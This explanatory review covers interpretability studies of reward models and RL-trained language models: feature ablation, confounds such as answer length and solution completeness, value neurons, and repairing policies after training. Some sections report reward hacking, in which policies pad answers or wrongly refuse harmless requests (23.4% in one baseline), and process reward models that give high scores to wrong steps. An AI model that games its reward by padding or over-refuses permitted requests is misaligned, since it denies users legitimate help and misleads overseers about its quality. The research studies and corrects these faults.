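Features that usually occur together cause a different problem. Suppose longer answers in the training comparisons are always more detailed, to the same degree. A long, detailed answer has an activity of 2 on both features, and a short, sparse one has an activity of 1 on both. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same margin, so the comparisons can't determine how training should divide the weight between the features.

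| Weight on length | Weight on detail | Margin, intact | Length removed | Detail removed | Padded answer against short one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Ablation is useful here because it distinguishes four models that agree on every training comparison. In the bottom row, removing length reverses the model's preference and removing detail strengthens it, although people preferred answers with more of both.

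The last column gives the margin for a padded answer, which is long (2) but no more detailed than the short one (1). It matches the column for removing detail, because a feature that is equal in both answers has no effect on the margin. Researchers can therefore use a few padded answers to check the labels. Suppose a model puts all its weight on a feature labeled "detail" that actually responds to length. Removing the feature lowers the margin to 0, as the second row predicts, so the ablation doesn't expose the wrong label. A padded answer does, because it would activate the feature and win by 1, where the table predicts a tie.

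### Sorting the training data by feature

Real reward models have thousands of features, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to investigate. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety in reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons. For each of an autoencoder's 16,384 features, they added up its activity over all the preferred answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻) and calculated

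s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. A feature that is equally active in both kinds of answer scores zero, which avoids the politeness problem. But the sums don't adjust for length, so if preferred answers tend to be longer, many features will score above zero for that reason alone.

GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched people's for more than 80%. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, is labelled as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but its published score is +0.59, which would mean that it is more active in the *preferred* answers. It may respond to refusals that name the harm, or the researchers may have published the score without its sign.

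Shi and colleagues changed the training data instead of ablating these features. They used the features to rank the training comparisons by how strongly the preferred answer was the safer one, then reversed the labels of a small number at the top and trained new reward models. The new models scored much lower on safety but only slightly lower on ordinary chat. In a separate run, discarding the lowest-ranked comparisons improved safety.

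The experiment is good evidence that the features identify comparisons from which a reward model can learn about safety. It doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on the 32 features, since a feature can be useful for sorting data even if it has no effect on the score.

### Incorrect steps with high scores

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, intervened on features in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A search procedure uses the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. In one example, a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5 received a score of 0.973. The researchers call such cases reward hacking, a term more often used for an AI system that learns to earn high scores through flaws in the reward.

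They labelled steps as hacked if they were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and all other steps as normal. Then they looked for features whose activity differed between the groups, keeping those with a *t*-statistic above 4. For each step, they set a chosen feature to a range of values *v*, ran the rest of the model each time, and averaged the results:

adjusted score = Σ P(v) × (score with the feature set to v),

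where P(v) is how common that value is across all steps. A step can then no longer gain from having an unusual amount of the feature.

The adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of normal steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either. The search compares candidates with each other, so a fall of 0.04 can change which one it continues, even though it is small relative to a score of 0.973. Accuracy rose for all six combinations of a reward model and a language model on both benchmarks. The average went from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

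That consistency is fairly convincing evidence that the adjustment is useful in practice, but it isn't clear that the features are specific to hacking. Hacked steps have high scores by definition, while the normal group includes both correct steps and low-scoring mistakes. Any feature that raises scores should therefore be more active in the hacked group, even if it raises them for good reasons. Comparing hacked steps with correct steps that scored equally high would remove this bias.

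Random features are also a weak control because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any given step. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing each tested feature with five others that have similar activation at the same positions in the text. The tested features still did more damage than their controls, even in the quarter with the weakest activation, so activation strength could not explain the result. Song and colleagues could apply the same control to their score changes. They could also run the search with the control features adjusted, since their accuracy results compare the adjusted reward model only with the original.

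### Good reasoning or a finished answer

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a feature can be misnamed. The researchers labelled 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward during reinforcement learning as good reasoning, and 1,000 that had earned a low reward as bad reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activity while it processed these solutions. A subset of the features separated the two groups, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is no separation and 1 is perfect, and could easily have been mistaken for reasoning features.

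However, 99% of the good solutions put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All the good solutions closed the section marked for reasoning, but only 83% of the bad ones did. The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier that used only these three cues ranked a random good solution above a random bad one 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the features largely track whether a solution is complete.

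Part of the separation also came from measuring it on features chosen because they separated the groups. Across all 16,384 features, the separation was only 0.005. Another autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, had no features that separated the groups.

Completeness may not be the whole explanation. A classifier that used all the words in a solution reached 84%, and 83% after the researchers deleted the cues about structure and answers, so other differences in wording must be enough to tell the groups apart. But the classifier may still have used the deleted cues when they were available, because the cues are redundant. The estimate for the three structural cues is also very uncertain, at 70% plus or minus 20 points.

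Nagilla and colleagues ran no ablations, but an ablation would not have corrected the features' name. If a reward model used one of these features, removing it would lower the scores of good solutions whether the feature tracked sound reasoning or a box around the answer. Researchers could find out which it tracked by scoring sound solutions with the box deleted and faulty ones with a box added.

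### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou found value neurons by training a probe to predict, from a model's activity before it began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, and those inputs are the value neurons. Each is one coordinate of the residual stream rather than a unit in the usual sense, so zeroing it deletes whatever the earlier layers have added there.

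They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had trained on mathematics. The intact model solved 75.2% of a set of 500 MATH problems. The table gives the average change over four early layers:

| Coordinates set to zero | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | −54.9 |
| Random | −0.6 |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | +1.2 |
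| Largest weights | −3.6 |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | −9.4 |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 alone cut accuracy to 1.2%, which is very strong evidence that they affect performance. To test whether the damage was specific to reasoning, the researchers also zeroed the value neurons in layer 2. Accuracy fell by 38.2 points on MATH, 40.2 on GSM8K and 16.0 on ARC, a set of science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another.

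This is only a single dissociation, because no other ablation impaired recall and spared reasoning. Reasoning may be easier to disrupt than recall because its answers are longer. Suppose the ablation causes a fatal mistake on 0.24% of tokens. A 300-token solution would then contain no such mistake about 49% of the time, which would lower accuracy on MATH from 75.2% to about 37%, as observed. A five-token factual answer would contain none 99% of the time, so accuracy on a recall test would fall by about half a point. The same rate of mistakes would explain the losses on GSM8K and ARC if their answers averaged about 235 and 90 tokens. These lengths are hypothetical, but the study didn't control for output length, so it can't rule out this explanation.

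Researchers could test it by asking for one-word answers to reasoning problems and long answers to factual questions. They could also give the ablated model a correct solution and measure how well it predicts each next token, so that early mistakes don't affect later steps.

Length can't explain why value neurons matter so much more than random ones on the same problems. The main rival explanation for this difference is that some coordinates have enormous activations, and deleting them disrupts everything downstream. Very small sets of neurons can have this kind of effect. In one language model with 72 billion parameters, disabling three neurons ruined its predictions.

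Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2 by zeroing four other targets associated with extreme activations or unusually influential weights. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activations, lowered accuracy on MATH by 9.4 points. Zeroing the other three changed it by between −2.0 and +0.8 points, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. The researchers also built and pruned the next-token probe in the same way as the value probe, so if the procedure simply picked out large coordinates, the two probes should have selected many of the same ones. Their selections overlapped by only 0.7%, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance.

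*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers indirect support from a related model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers split the contributions of 50 influential features into parts along and perpendicular to the dominant direction of the model's activity. Removing only the perpendicular parts caused 92% as much damage as removing the whole features, so large effects can occur in this model without disturbing the dominant direction.

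Extreme activations now seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least in layer 2. But the losses were larger in the other three layers, where the researchers didn't run the four extra controls. They still list large activations as a possible confound, along with whether probes trained on different samples of the model's answers would select the same neurons. The missing control would remove a set of coordinates in each layer with the same activation sizes as that layer's value neurons.

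Even with a perfect control for size, it would be doubtful that the "value neurons" deserve their name. A model could solve a problem without predicting whether it will succeed, so it isn't obvious why deleting that prediction should make the model fail. The neurons might instead carry information about the problem that is useful both for solving it and for guessing how hard it is. Question length alone predicted success nearly as well as the value neurons did (0.62 against 0.67 on average, where 0.5 is guessing). In one of the four models tested, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. To support the claim that the neurons function as a value signal, researchers could replace their values with those from an easier or harder problem and check whether the model's stated confidence changes while its ability to solve the problem stays the same.

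### Dopamine neurons

The researchers also looked for "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. For each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the solution several times and estimated how much that paragraph had changed the chance of a correct answer:

δ(t) = γV(t) − V(t − 1),

where V is the estimated chance of success and γ, a discount factor, is almost 1. A probe then learned to predict δ from the model's activity. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found an important step and dipped when it made a mistake.

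Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a larger model moved the peaks and troughs of a later neuron that tracks the reward prediction error, δ. Zeroing a random 20% changed them little. The researchers take this to suggest that the value neurons and the neurons that track δ form a connected system. But losing the value neurons might instead disrupt reasoning in general, in which case most later neurons involved in reasoning should change too. Recording neurons that respond just as strongly during reasoning but don't track δ would be a useful control.

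When the model chose each next paragraph with the help of the dopamine probe, its accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. This is good evidence that the probed activity contains information about progress, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

### What the score and the policy depend on

A language model trained on a reward model's scores doesn't use the reward model when it later answers questions. Removing a feature from the reward model after training changes the scores but not the answers, so showing that the scores depend on a feature doesn't show that the trained language model depends on it too.

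A feature can also affect the policy even if it never decides a test comparison. In the example with two equally polite answers, politeness had no effect on the preference. But during training the policy can write politer answers than either of these, and the reward model will give them higher scores. Testing preferences on a fixed set of answers can therefore underestimate how much a feature matters in training.

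The timing of the removal matters too, and a standard form of training makes it possible to calculate how much. The policy tries to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy π₀. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer *y* after training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. Suppose that the reward is the sum of a sound part and a part that rewards padding. A concise answer gets 1 from the sound part and 0 from the padding part, while a padded answer gets 0 and 2. The original policy gives both answers a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

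| What the researchers do | Probability of the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Train on the full reward | 73% |
| Remove the padding part before training | 27% |
| Train on the full reward, then remove the padding part from the reward model | 73% |
| The same, then continue training on the sound part | 50% |
| The same, but also penalise padding as strongly as training had rewarded it | 12% |

Removing the padding part before training resembles a gene knockout from birth, because the policy develops without that influence. Removing it afterwards and continuing to train doesn't fully undo the damage. The new training uses the already trained policy as its reference, and that policy favours padding, so the old reward still contributes to the result. An explicit penalty cancels that contribution, but the sound part then counts twice, once from each round of training. If the later training used the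 original policy as its reference instead, the ideal result would be 27%, the same as for early removal. Real training might not reach that figure, because a policy that rarely writes concise answers has few chances to learn that they score well.

### Repairing a policy afterwards

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, carried out the later kind of removal. They assumed the original reward model was unavailable and trained a new network to reconstruct the reward from the difference between a language model's answers before and after training. The reconstruction's rankings correlated with those of the real reward at 0.81 to 0.89. As they acknowledge, different rewards can produce the same policy, so the features they found in the reconstruction may not exist in the original reward model.

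They split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and collected examples of hacked answers, such as needlessly long ones. They counted a feature as a hacking feature if it added to the reward on those examples and its average contribution there was more than two standard deviations above normal. They found 22 for excessive length and 19 for excessive caution. Then they continued training the policy on the reconstructed reward, with the hacking features either removed or penalized.

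| Measure | Original training | Features removed | Features penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward in a synthetic test | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Excess of the flawed reward over the true one | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Win rate against answers of the same length | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

Both methods improved every measure, and penalising the features worked better than removing them, as we would expect from the calculation. The results were also better than those of five other remedies, including a penalty on length. However, the comparison doesn't include a policy trained further with the same number of *other* features removed, so some of the improvement might come from extra training on the reconstructed reward rather than from removing these particular features.

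None of these studies removes the same feature from a reward both before and after training the policy, though Beigi and colleagues came close. To check their reconstruction, they trained new policies from the original starting point on the complete reconstructed reward, and these performed almost as well as the policies they imitated. Repeating that training without the hacking features would show what early removal does.

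*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines neurons linked to semantic roles, such as who performs an action in a sentence. In some models, the researchers zeroed the neurons' weights and then trained the model on the task, which tests whether it needs those neurons to learn. In others, they trained a small output stage first and then zeroed the neurons, which tests whether they are needed to use what the model already represents. Removing the neurons after training lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 small and 0.8% in the larger GPT-2 medium, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Because the two tests used different models, it's unclear from these results whether a network that needs certain neurons after training could have learned without them.

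### Features inside the trained policy

Finding a feature that a trained policy uses doesn't prove that the reward created it. The positions of value neurons, for example, overlapped substantially between a model trained by reinforcement learning and the model it started from. At the top 1%, the two sets shared 28% of their combined members, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that, in models trained on mazes, directions associated with positive and negative reward affected behaviours such as refusal and backtracking. The directions had the same effects in models that had never trained on a maze, and the researchers conclude that training recruited a direction that already existed.

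A feature that appears to be new does not necessarily explain what the policy has learned. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a language model with a version of it trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that finds features across two models at once. The features specific to the trained version reappeared when they repeated the analysis from different random starts. But in 100 paired tests, ablating these features had no detectably more specific effect on the task than ablating random features of similar size. A test of that size could easily have missed a small effect.
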